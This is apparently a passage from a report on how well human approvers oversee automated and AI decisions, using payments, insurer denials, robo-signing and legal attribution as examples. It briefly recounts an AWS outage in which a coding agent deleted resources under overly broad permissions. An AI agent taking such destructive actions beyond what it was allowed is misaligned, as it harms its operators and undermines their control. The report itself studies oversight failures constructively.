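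At least one denial was later reversed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in federal court in California, the judge dismissed the main claim for benefits in March 2025 but let two others proceed, one for breach of the duty to act in plan members' interests and one under the state's unfair competition law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though that label doesn't affect whether a doctor read the claim. One of the three remaining plaintiffs dropped out in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation*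 (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that plan members asked the court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date.

### Whether a second check helps

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than payments offices have, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, found 13 studies of the practice and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

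*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without help. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by saying "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records.

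The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Almost everyone did the required double check, but hardly anyone did it independently. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Checks took over six minutes on average.

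Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do it. The checking itself may not explain the difference, because nurses may have chosen it on calmer shifts, or the more careful nurses may have chosen it more often. The study observed only 36 independent checks where the rule applied, too few to show how well they work. It does show that a rule requiring two people will mostly produce primed checks unless the procedure keeps the second person from learning the first person's answer before checking.

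Omar's check is primed too, because he sees the agent's proposal and Dana's tick before he opens the invoice. Two experiments from 2000 suggest how this affects people who work with automated aids. In both, participants did simulated flight tasks with a computer that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong advice.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews missed problems the computer hadn't reported, and followed its wrong advice, as often as individuals did. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong advice but did not help them notice unreported problems. For an approver, an invoice that the agent never entered is an unreported problem, and checking the approval page more carefully will not reveal it.

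Holding people accountable worked better than giving them a partner. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Participants in experiments like these were not professional approvers working through a year of invoices, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The result still suggests that Omar will check more carefully if he expects someone to ask why he approved a particular payment.

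### People checking today's AI systems

Newer experiments have found similar problems with language models. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's suggestions available. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received only sound suggestions. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to question its output.

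In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some of them had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Others picked the tests that were easy and enjoyable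 to grade. An approver with too many invoices and no guidance may also spend the time on the pleasant ones.

The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, and few other studies would help a payments office predict how well its own reviewers will perform. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures of accountability in the 122 studies they reviewed. Governance research does not measure how well people oversee models, although technical research does measure the models' errors. A company that wants to know how good its approvers are has to test them itself.

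### What the logs can and cannot show

Suppose that Omar has 10 hours a month for his 2,000 payments. That is 18 seconds each, compared with the two minutes that a proper check takes. The finance director wants to know what he does with them. She can start with data that the payments system already has, and then run tests of her own:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
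| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the invoice | Care, when Omar left the page open during lunch |
| Approval rate | A reviewer who never refuses anything | Carelessness, when the proposals are good |
| Bursts of approvals | Someone selecting the whole queue | Carelessness, when Omar read the invoices first and clicked afterwards |
| Reversals after a complaint | Wrong decisions that the reviewer let through | Good work, when the people affected rarely complain |
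| Second reading of a sample | Disagreement between two careful readers | Good work, when errors are too rare to appear in the sample |
| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that the reviewer misses | Good work, when the planted mistakes are too easy |

Review time is better evidence that an approver skipped a review than that they did one. Nobody can read an invoice in a second, but a person can look at one for two minutes while thinking about something else. An average also hides how the time was divided between payments. If Omar spends 3 seconds on each of 1,900 routine payments and five minutes on each of the other 100, he averages about 18 seconds, and he may be doing a better job than someone who gives every payment 18 seconds.

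Time per case also makes a bad target, because a manager who looks only at speed can mistake careful review for poor work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’*, report that Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, found errors in the files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would have led to a denial. Day said her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster.

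The approval rate says little over a short period. If 4 wrong proposals reach Omar in an average month and he catches 80% of them, he rejects 3.2 and approves more than 99.8% of the queue. Someone who approved everything would score 100%. The better question is how often a careful reviewer would reject nothing at all. If errors arrive at random, the chance is

P(no rejections) = e^(−expected number of rejections)

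For one month, that is e^(−3.2), or about 4%. If Omar catches only 1.6 errors a month, because he tends to miss what Dana missed, the chance is 20%, so one month without a rejection proves nothing. But over three months, the chance is below 1% even at that lower rate, and the finance director would have good reason to investigate. She should also check whether his rejections were justified, because a reviewer who knows about this test can pass it by occasionally rejecting a harmless invoice.

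Complaints are a tempting measure because other people do the checking for free. According to ProPublica, the chair of a US House committee wrote to Cigna after the report that high rates of reversal on appeal would suggest that patients were paying for care their contracts covered. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans. In 2023, these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. About 12% of the refusals were appealed, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those appealed.

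Nearly a tenth of all the refusals were therefore overturned on appeal. We can infer little from this about the 88% that were not appealed, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal can bring in new information. Omar's company would have an even more lopsided sample, because a supplier who is underpaid will phone the next day, but one who is paid twice may say nothing.

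### Rereading a sample of approved cases

The finance director could have someone else recheck 100 of the payments that Omar approved. The second reader should not know his decision, because it will influence theirs. This method works well for decisions about a person, such as suspending a sole trader. Two careful readers will often disagree about such cases, and their disagreements show where the evidence or the rules are unclear.

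Errors in payments are too rare for a random sample to show whether Omar really reviews them, just as they were too rare when he sampled a batch. A random 100 payments would include a wrong one only about 18% of the time if he approved everything blindly, and about 4% of the time if he worked carefully, so most samples would look perfect either way. Rechecking payments to new bank accounts would probably find more errors, but the result wouldn't be a valid estimate for the whole queue.

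### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among the real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do this with their baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into an ordinary suitcase. At Omar's company, it could work as follows:

1. The internal auditor copies real invoices and changes one thing in each, such as the amount or the bank account. She bases the changes on mistakes that the company has actually made or suffered.
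2. Before the test begins, she sends the list to the external auditor, so that nobody can later pass off a real mistake as a test.
3. The gateway mixes about ten of these payments a month into Omar's queue. Omar sees the usual tick, but the record must not contain a check by Dana that she never made.
4. The gateway refuses to send any test payment to the bank, whatever Omar decides.
5. Omar learns the result soon afterwards, while he can still remember what he looked at.

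After five months, Omar has seen 50 seeded errors. If he has missed 10, the best estimate of his miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. He could therefore be approving 0.4 to 1.3 of the 4 wrong payments that reach him each month. If Lena has missed only 6 of 50, the difference may be due to chance, so the company should not rank them on these results.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. Someone who misses 5% of errors will get through 60 tests without a miss about one time in 20, because 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 5%. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. To show that Omar misses fewer than 1% of errors, the company would need about 300 tests in a row without a miss, which would take two and a half years at ten tests a month.

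The results can also overstate how well a reviewer normally spots errors, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Only 0.2% of the payments that reach Omar are wrong. Ten seeded errors raise this to 0.7%, and 50 in a single month would raise it to 2.6%, so he may be more alert during the test than usual. This is a reason to run the tests permanently, since the extra alertness would then also help him catch real errors.

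The choice of planted errors also matters, because the real errors that reach Omar are those Dana missed, which are probably harder than average. If the auditor can spare the effort, she can plant some errors before Dana's check and track which ones each reviewer misses. Suppose Dana misses 20 of 100, and Omar then misses 12 of those 20. He misses 60% of the errors that get past her, which is what the earlier formula gives for a dependence of 0.5. With only 20 cases, the interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%, but even the lower end is nearly twice his 20% miss rate on the other tests. Omar's check would then be much less useful than those tests suggested.

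Staff should know that the company plants errors in invoices, but not when. If missing a single planted error can cost someone a bonus, colleagues will start to warn each other about invoices they suspect are tests, and the auditor's results will reflect how well those warnings spread rather than how carefully approvers review.

### Making the review possible

If Omar misses too much, he may simply have too much to check. His 10 hours are enough for 300 payments at two minutes each, so the company could send him only those most likely to be wrong. Suppose that he misses 60% of errors when he has 18 seconds and 20% when he has two minutes. By skimming all 2,000 payments, he catches 1.6 of the 4 wrong ones. How he does with 300 depends on how well the company chooses them:

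| The 300 payments contain | Errors that Omar catches |
|---|---|
| 3 of the 4 errors | 2.4 |
| 2 of the 4 errors | 1.6 |
| 0.6 of the 4 errors (a random choice) | 0.5 |

With these miss rates, sending Omar fewer cases will catch more errors only if the selected cases contain more than half of the errors. The auditor can also test this by planting seeded errors before the selection and counting how many reach him. For the other 1,700 payments, the record should name the standing rule that approved them and the rule's owner, instead of a manager who never saw them.

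Asking approvers for their own judgement before they see the proposal makes the check more independent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they rely on an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first. In the experiment, with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. Omar could type in the amount and the last four digits of the bank account from the invoice, and the page could then show whether they match the proposal. At 20 seconds each, this would add 100 minutes a month for 300 payments, but 11 hours for all 2,000, which is more than he has. Whoever decides whether to suspend a trader could read the evidence and note a view before seeing the fraud score.

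Requiring written reasons makes approvers accountable, but it can also discourage them from rejecting payments. If Omar can approve with one tap but has to write a paragraph to reject, rejecting takes more work, and the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that he will do it less often. For high-risk payments, the page could require one specific fact whichever way he decides, such as whom he phoned about the new bank account. The finance director could also pick one approved payment a week and ask him to explain it to her. That takes five minutes and makes him accountable for the accuracy of his decisions, as the participants in the flight experiments were.

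None of this helps if saying no gets a reviewer into trouble. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered also describes naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, which used software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. According to internal documents, the company set a target in 2023 of keeping actual stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Staff were formally free to depart from the prediction but had little freedom to do so in practice. Omar's company can check for milder pressure by counting how many of his rejections someone later overruled and finding out why. If a sales director can get rejected payments through by phoning the finance director, Omar will soon stop rejecting them.

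### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that repairs like these are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions and argues that people are unable to do what the policies expect. Worse, in his view, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

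A calculation for Omar's company supports Green's concern about false security by showing that an ineffective reviewer can do harm. Without Omar, 4 wrong payments go out each month. With him, 0.8 do, if he misses 20%. But the clerks and the people who maintain the software may become less careful because they rely on him. If 20 errors a month then reach him, he lets 4 through, and the company gains nothing from his work. If he misses 60%, fewer than 7 errors a month are enough to cancel the benefit, so the approval step can do net harm after a much smaller drop in care.

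People may fail at oversight because of how organisations set it up. Faas and colleagues adopt an account by Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Stephan had 58 seconds for each document, and if ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors had no patient file to read, so neither case is much evidence of what people can do under good conditions. But the doctors in Pakistan had training and only six cases to diagnose, and the wrong suggestions still misled them. Better conditions will probably reduce the problem without removing it.

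Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A human can also slow a process down, or treat someone with a dignity that a machine cannot offer. A sole trader facing suspension may well value the chance to talk to somebody. These are legitimate aims, but a company that involves a person for these reasons should not also count that person as a second check.

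Green would still allow human oversight in some cases. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it justify using one, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A private company need not hold a public review, but it can ask for the same evidence. For Omar's payments, seeded errors can provide that evidence, because each payment can be checked against its invoice.

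The fraud score for sole traders is harder to defend. Often nobody can tell whether a suspended trader would have gone on to cheat the company, so the auditor can plant cases with known answers only for obvious mistakes, such as evidence about the wrong person. If the score is no better than a guess, even a conscientious reviewer has little basis for correcting it, and the signature mainly makes the guess look considered. Before asking anyone to approve a suspension, the company should therefore test the score against past cases in which it established whether there was fraud.

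## Assigning responsibility after a borrowed or nominal sign-off

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors, so a wrong payment will eventually go out with Omar's name on the approval. The company will then want to know who caused the loss and who should bear it. Blaming Omar because his name is in the log will leave the cause in place if someone else used his login or if he had only 12 seconds to review each invoice.

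### The order of an investigation

If the money left within the past few hours, someone should call the bank first, since a bank can sometimes recall a transfer. The investigation can then proceed in this order:

1. Secure the records. Stop automatic deletion, copy the logs to a place that nobody involved can reach, and ask the bank and the software supplier to keep theirs. Suspend the login, but do not delete the account.
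2. Establish who or what used the credential. Compare the device, network address and time with where Omar was, and look for programs that had his password or could act in his open session.
3. Reconstruct what that person or program could see, including the amount on the approval page and the invoice as it was at the time.
4. Find out who allowed the arrangement. Someone may have asked for the login, offered it, or noticed the sharing and said nothing.
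5. Ask who gained. Compare the payee's bank account with earlier ones and look for links between the payee and the staff.

The records come first because some of them are deleted on a schedule, and because people who might want to alter the rest would be warned by an interview. The second step has to come before the third, since what Omar could see hardly matters if Dana signed. Motive comes last because an investigator who already suspects someone will tend to read every ambiguous entry against that person. If there are signs of fraud, though, the company should immediately hold other payments to the same supplier.

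Nobody who proposed, checked or approved the payment should run the investigation, and neither should the log's administrator.

### What a log entry proves

The entry "user=omar action=approve" shows that the payments system received an approval in a session opened with Omar's credential. The entry would be the same if someone else had used the credential, if a program had been clicking in Omar's browser, or if Omar had approved the payment without looking at it.

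Other evidence can make the entry more informative. Suppose that calendars and interviews suggest Dana made 300 of the 2,000 approvals under Omar's name in May. An approval picked at random then has a 15% chance of being hers. Suppose also that she made 90% of hers on her own computer, and that Omar made 1% of his 1,700 there, when he stopped at her desk to ask about an invoice. The chance that an approval from her computer is hers is:

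270 ÷ (270 + 17) ≈ 94%

That evidence is enough to justify changing how the office works. It's a weaker basis for dismissing someone over a single payment, because Omar himself would have made about one in 17 of the approvals from that computer.

### How the law attributes an electronic act

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 9, published by the West Virginia Legislature as *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, attributes an electronic signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Whoever relies on the signature can show this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the signer. The signature's legal effect depends separately on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law.

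California courts have applied the state's version of section 9 to employers who claimed that staff had signed arbitration agreements electronically. The employer lost in *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), where a manager said an employee had signed but did not adequately explain how she knew the signature was his. The employer also lost in *Bannister v. Marinidence Opco* (2021), where the employee denied signing and there was evidence that someone else at work could have signed in with her details. Once Omar's company knows that he shares his login, it would have similar trouble proving that any particular approval is his.

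In one example from the official comment on section 9, an employee types another person's name on a purchase order with that person's authority, and the law treats the signature as that person's own act. If Dana used Omar's login to place an order with his permission, a supplier could therefore argue that the signature was legally his. This would not mean that he reviewed the order, or that the company allowed him to lend his login.

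The act also covers "electronic agents", programs that act without an individual's review. It treats them as tools of the people who use them, and lets them form a contract even if nobody knew its terms. The Arizona Legislature's version of section 9, *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature*, explicitly attributes a signature to a person if it was the act of that person or their electronic agent. The section doesn't settle whose agent a program is when Dana instructs it and it runs under Omar's account.

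The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 2024, is more helpful on that question. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, and it covers systems that can form or perform contracts without requiring human review. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

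In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may identify this person:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled the limits within which it operated, and the action itself;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade customs and the parties' usual practice.

The list is open-ended, but it does not include whose login the system used. If an agent ordered office chairs under Omar's account, most of these factors would point to his company as the responsible party.

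UNCITRAL stresses that attribution in this sense only links an action to a person rather than to the machine. It does not verify who sent a message or decide who is liable. Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected actions, such as when the company's agent offers €48,000 for goods that cost €4,800. The seller cannot rely on that offer if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

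Companies that trade through agents can settle some of this by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute. The terms build on the Model Law, but the institute has not yet adopted them.

Companies have also had to answer for how their software treated customers and workers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the 2026 case about automatic suspensions, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber, and Uber has appealed. Neither case involved a borrowed login, so they show only that a company cannot expect to shift responsibility to its software.

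### Claims against each party

When a payment goes wrong, the company should first ask the recipient to return the money. If that fails, it can consider what each of the others did:

| Party | Main point against them | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lender of the credential | Broke the duty to keep it private and removed the second check | Had no workable way to appoint a deputy |
| Borrower | Missed the error and signed as someone else | Acted on a manager's instructions |
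| Manager who tolerated it | Knew, or ignored clear signs, and kept the deadlines that caused it | Could not reasonably have noticed |
| Organisation | Chose the staffing, the software and the controls | Took reasonable precautions, which staff concealed ways around |
| Software supplier | The product misread the invoice or lacked a promised control | The customer configured it badly or bypassed the control |

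Outsiders will usually claim against the organisation, since employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The organisation cannot always recover the money from its staff. German labour courts, for instance, generally require nothing from an employee who was only slightly careless, divide the loss between employer and employee after ordinary negligence, and allow full recovery for intentional harm.

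The claim against the supplier depends mainly on the contract, which often caps damages. The Model Law doesn't change such claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so Omar's company can't use it to recover an overpayment.

If the review was only nominal, the right person still signed, so the company has to show that Omar failed to do what it could reasonably expect of him. His workload becomes part of the evidence.

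### Many hands and the nearest human

Each party in the table can claim that its contribution was too small to matter. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

Thompson argues against blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and against blaming the whole group, because individuals can then avoid personal responsibility. He would hold people personally responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. It is no excuse that someone else would have done the same, or that the person didn't know something they should have known.

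By this standard, several people can be responsible for one payment without each bearing all the blame. Omar knew that he was lending his login, but he did not know about the particular invoice. Dana may have felt unable to refuse her manager.

Nian and colleagues usually trace responsibility along a chain, from the user through the agent to the service it calls. For outcomes that several parties produce together, they propose recovering the whole network of interactions instead. The records have to make this possible, because investigators who have only one chain will tend to assign responsibility to whoever appears at the end of it.

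The person who signed off is often the wrong one to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

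An approver can easily become such a crumple zone. When Omar has only seconds for each payment, his signature makes him the obvious person to blame for errors he had little chance of catching. An investigator still has to ask how much control the approver had, because Elish's cases don't show that the nearest human is always blameless.

### How much the signer should answer for

There is a serious case for holding signers fully answerable. Other people rely on a signature because someone has vouched for the decision. If Omar can escape responsibility by saying he was busy, he has less reason to read the invoices. The flight simulator experiments suggest that people check better when they expect to justify themselves. A strict rule is also simple to apply, and it gives signers a reason to object to a bad arrangement before anything goes wrong.

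Holding the signer responsible is fair only if they had the time and information to review the request and the power to refuse it. Otherwise, the threat of blame cannot improve the review, and managers can keep a cheap process while the signer carries the risk. A rule that made signers pay for every error would also penalize careful ones. Even when Omar works carefully, he misses an average of 0.8 wrong payments a month. At €2,000 each, he would owe about €19,200 a year.

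The reply is convincing about the outcome of a decision, but less so about what the signer claims to have done. Jeffrey Stephan, the GMAC employee who signed 10,000 documents a month, had too little time to check the loans, but he didn't need more time to know that he was swearing to facts he had not checked. It seems fair to hold him answerable for that false statement, and whoever set the workload answerable for the unreliable process. Omar shouldn't record that he reviewed an invoice when he has only seen it in a list, and the company should let him decline to sign off without punishing him for the delay.

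### Who paid for robo-signing

Stephan's signatures were genuine, but DocX, a US company that prepared mortgage documents, produced borrowed sign-offs on well over a million documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2013), which DocX's parent company accepted as accurate, describes the scheme. DocX's clients had authorised particular employees to sign for them, but from 2003 to 2009 other workers signed in those employees' names, and notaries falsely certified the signatures. DocX trained new signers to imitate the real signatures, tested them, and taped samples to their tables.

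Some employees worried that this was illegal. To reassure them, DocX's president, Lorraine Brown, introduced forms in which the authorised signer "delegated" the job to a surrogate. The forms didn't create a genuine delegated approval, because the surrogate still signed as the authorised signer without the clients' knowledge. When the parent company, Lender Processing Services (LPS), confronted Brown in 2009, she falsely blamed two "rogue" employees, which shows how easily the person who designed an arrangement can shift responsibility to the people who carried it out.

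Brown herself was held responsible, in both federal and state courts. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. She also agreed to plead guilty to forgery and perjury in Missouri, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe* (2012), and was sentenced in Michigan for racketeering, according to WFNT's *Fmr Mortgage Processor President to Serve 40 Months to 20 Years* (2013).

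LPS avoided prosecution by paying $35 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. to Pay $35 Million* explains that the company had investigated the scheme, reported its findings, cooperated and repaired the damage, and that Brown had hidden the practice from senior management and auditors. The payment comes to at most $35 per false document, compared with the $5 to $15 that DocX charged for each. The company also settled with most of the states. The Arizona Attorney General's *Horne Announces a $120 Million Settlement with Lender Processing Services, Inc* (2013) puts the total at $120 million, while Mortgage News Daily's *LPS Settles DocX Robo-Signing Litigation with 46 States* includes one more state and puts it at $127 million.

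The largest sums came from the companies that collected mortgage payments and ran foreclosures. In 2012, the five biggest agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* lists Ally Financial, formerly GMAC, as one of the five. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*, $20 billion was relief for homeowners, such as reducing their debts, and $5 billion was cash. About $1.5 billion of the cash was for people who had lost their homes. Bank regulators separately required 13 companies to provide $9.3 billion in payments and other assistance, according to Orrick, a law firm. These totals cover many kinds of foreclosure abuse, not only false signatures.

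Regulators also ordered changes to the work itself. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2011) against Citibank is typical in its concern with conditions as well as signatures (the OCC supervises national banks in the US). Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to introduce:

- an auditable trail for the facts in each affidavit;
- enough staff for the expected workload, with a review of workloads every six months;
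- training, and regular compliance tests by people independent of the business;
- fees for outside firms that took accuracy into account and did not depend solely on volume or speed.

The 2012 settlement added an independent monitor and penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeated ones. Its new standards were to last three and a half years, according to Mondaq's *Final Agreement Filed in Attorneys General $25 Billion Settlement with Servicers*.

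The controls support the reply to the strict view, since regulators tried to give signers the time and information they had lacked. Regulators did less to give them the power to refuse. The Citibank order required audit and compliance programmes to have enough authority, but its list of required processes does not expressly protect an employee who declines to sign. The penalties are weaker evidence about who deserved blame. Prosecutors could prove that Brown had lied and organised the scheme, and regulators could collect far more from banks than from clerks, but neither fact shows that the people who signed did nothing wrong.

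### Responsibility for the AWS outage

The AWS outage of December 2025 is harder to judge, because Amazon blames user error while the newspaper's sources put more weight on the coding agent. On the strict view, the engineer who started the agent is responsible for what it did. That would be fair if the engineer knew how much the agent could delete and had a real chance to stop it. But Amazon said the permissions were broader than expected, so the engineer may not have known. Someone else may also have set up the role, so even if the cause was user error, the engineer may not have been the one who made it.

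Amazon both employed the engineer and made the agent. Calling the event user error protects the product's reputation, as Elish would predict, though this doesn't make the explanation false. Amazon's response went beyond the engineer and included a review of the incident and new safeguards. Amazon says no customers asked about the interruption, so there may have been little loss to allocate. If customers had lost anything, it would have mattered little to them whether the engineer or the agent was at fault, since Amazon was responsible for both.

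### A payment of €48,000 in Omar's name

On Friday 29 May, before Omar's company changes its procedures, its software proposes payment 3968, which would pay a furniture supplier €48,000 for a €4,800 invoice. Dana marks it as checked. Omar is in a budget meeting, so she logs in as him and approves it. The company notices the error in June, when a colleague compares the bank statement with the invoices. By then the supplier is insolvent, and the €43,200 overpayment is probably lost.

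Suppose first that the company keeps a poor record:

```
2026-05-29 14:41:10 UTC  user=dana  action=check    payment=3968
2026-05-29 14:41:52 UTC  user=omar  action=approve  payment=3968
```

Omar says he was in the meeting. Dana, afraid for her job, says he must have approved it on his laptop. The log fits both stories. Someone has since replaced the invoice file with a corrected copy, and nobody can tell whether the software misread the amount or Dana typed it in.

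With a good record, the system has also stored the device, the approval page, the original invoice and the software's output. The company has preserved the relevant messages and compares the two cases:

| Question | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use Omar's credential? | Yes | Yes |
| Who used it? | Omar or Dana | Almost certainly Dana, on her computer, while Omar was presenting his budget |
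| What could that person see? | Unknown | €48,000 on the page, next to an invoice for €4,800 |
| Where did the wrong amount come from? | Unknown | The software misread a decimal comma, as it did on five other invoices that week |
| Who allowed the arrangement? | Depends on whom the investigator believes | Omar, who wrote in March: "Please use my login for the month-end run" |
| Did Dana or Omar gain from it? | Unknown | No sign of it: the bank account was the supplier's usual one, and neither had links to the firm |
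| Did Dana read the invoice? | Unknown | Still unknown |
| Who should bear the loss? | Not a question for the log | Not a question for the log |

With the poor record, the company would probably blame Omar for a decision he did not make, or drop the matter. With the good record, it can divide responsibility. Dana overlooked a visible error and signed as Omar. Omar did not choose to pay €48,000, but he removed the second check by asking her to use his login. The finance director had let the company rely on a single approver. The software supplier may owe compensation for the misread invoices, depending on the contract.

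The record alone cannot show how much of the loss Omar's decision caused, since he might have missed the error too. If he would have caught 80% of the errors that got past Dana, the expected loss from lending her the login is €34,560. If his checks depended heavily on hers and he would have caught only 40%, it is €17,280. Neither figure is an amount Omar owes. Tests with planted errors could show which estimate is closer, which matters when the company decides whether to repair the second check or replace it with something better.

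The finance director has promised not to punish honest answers about sharing credentials, and she should keep that promise even though the answer was expensive. She can still claim against the insolvent supplier and the software company. She should also have someone correct the other five payments made that day, because their recipients may still have the money.
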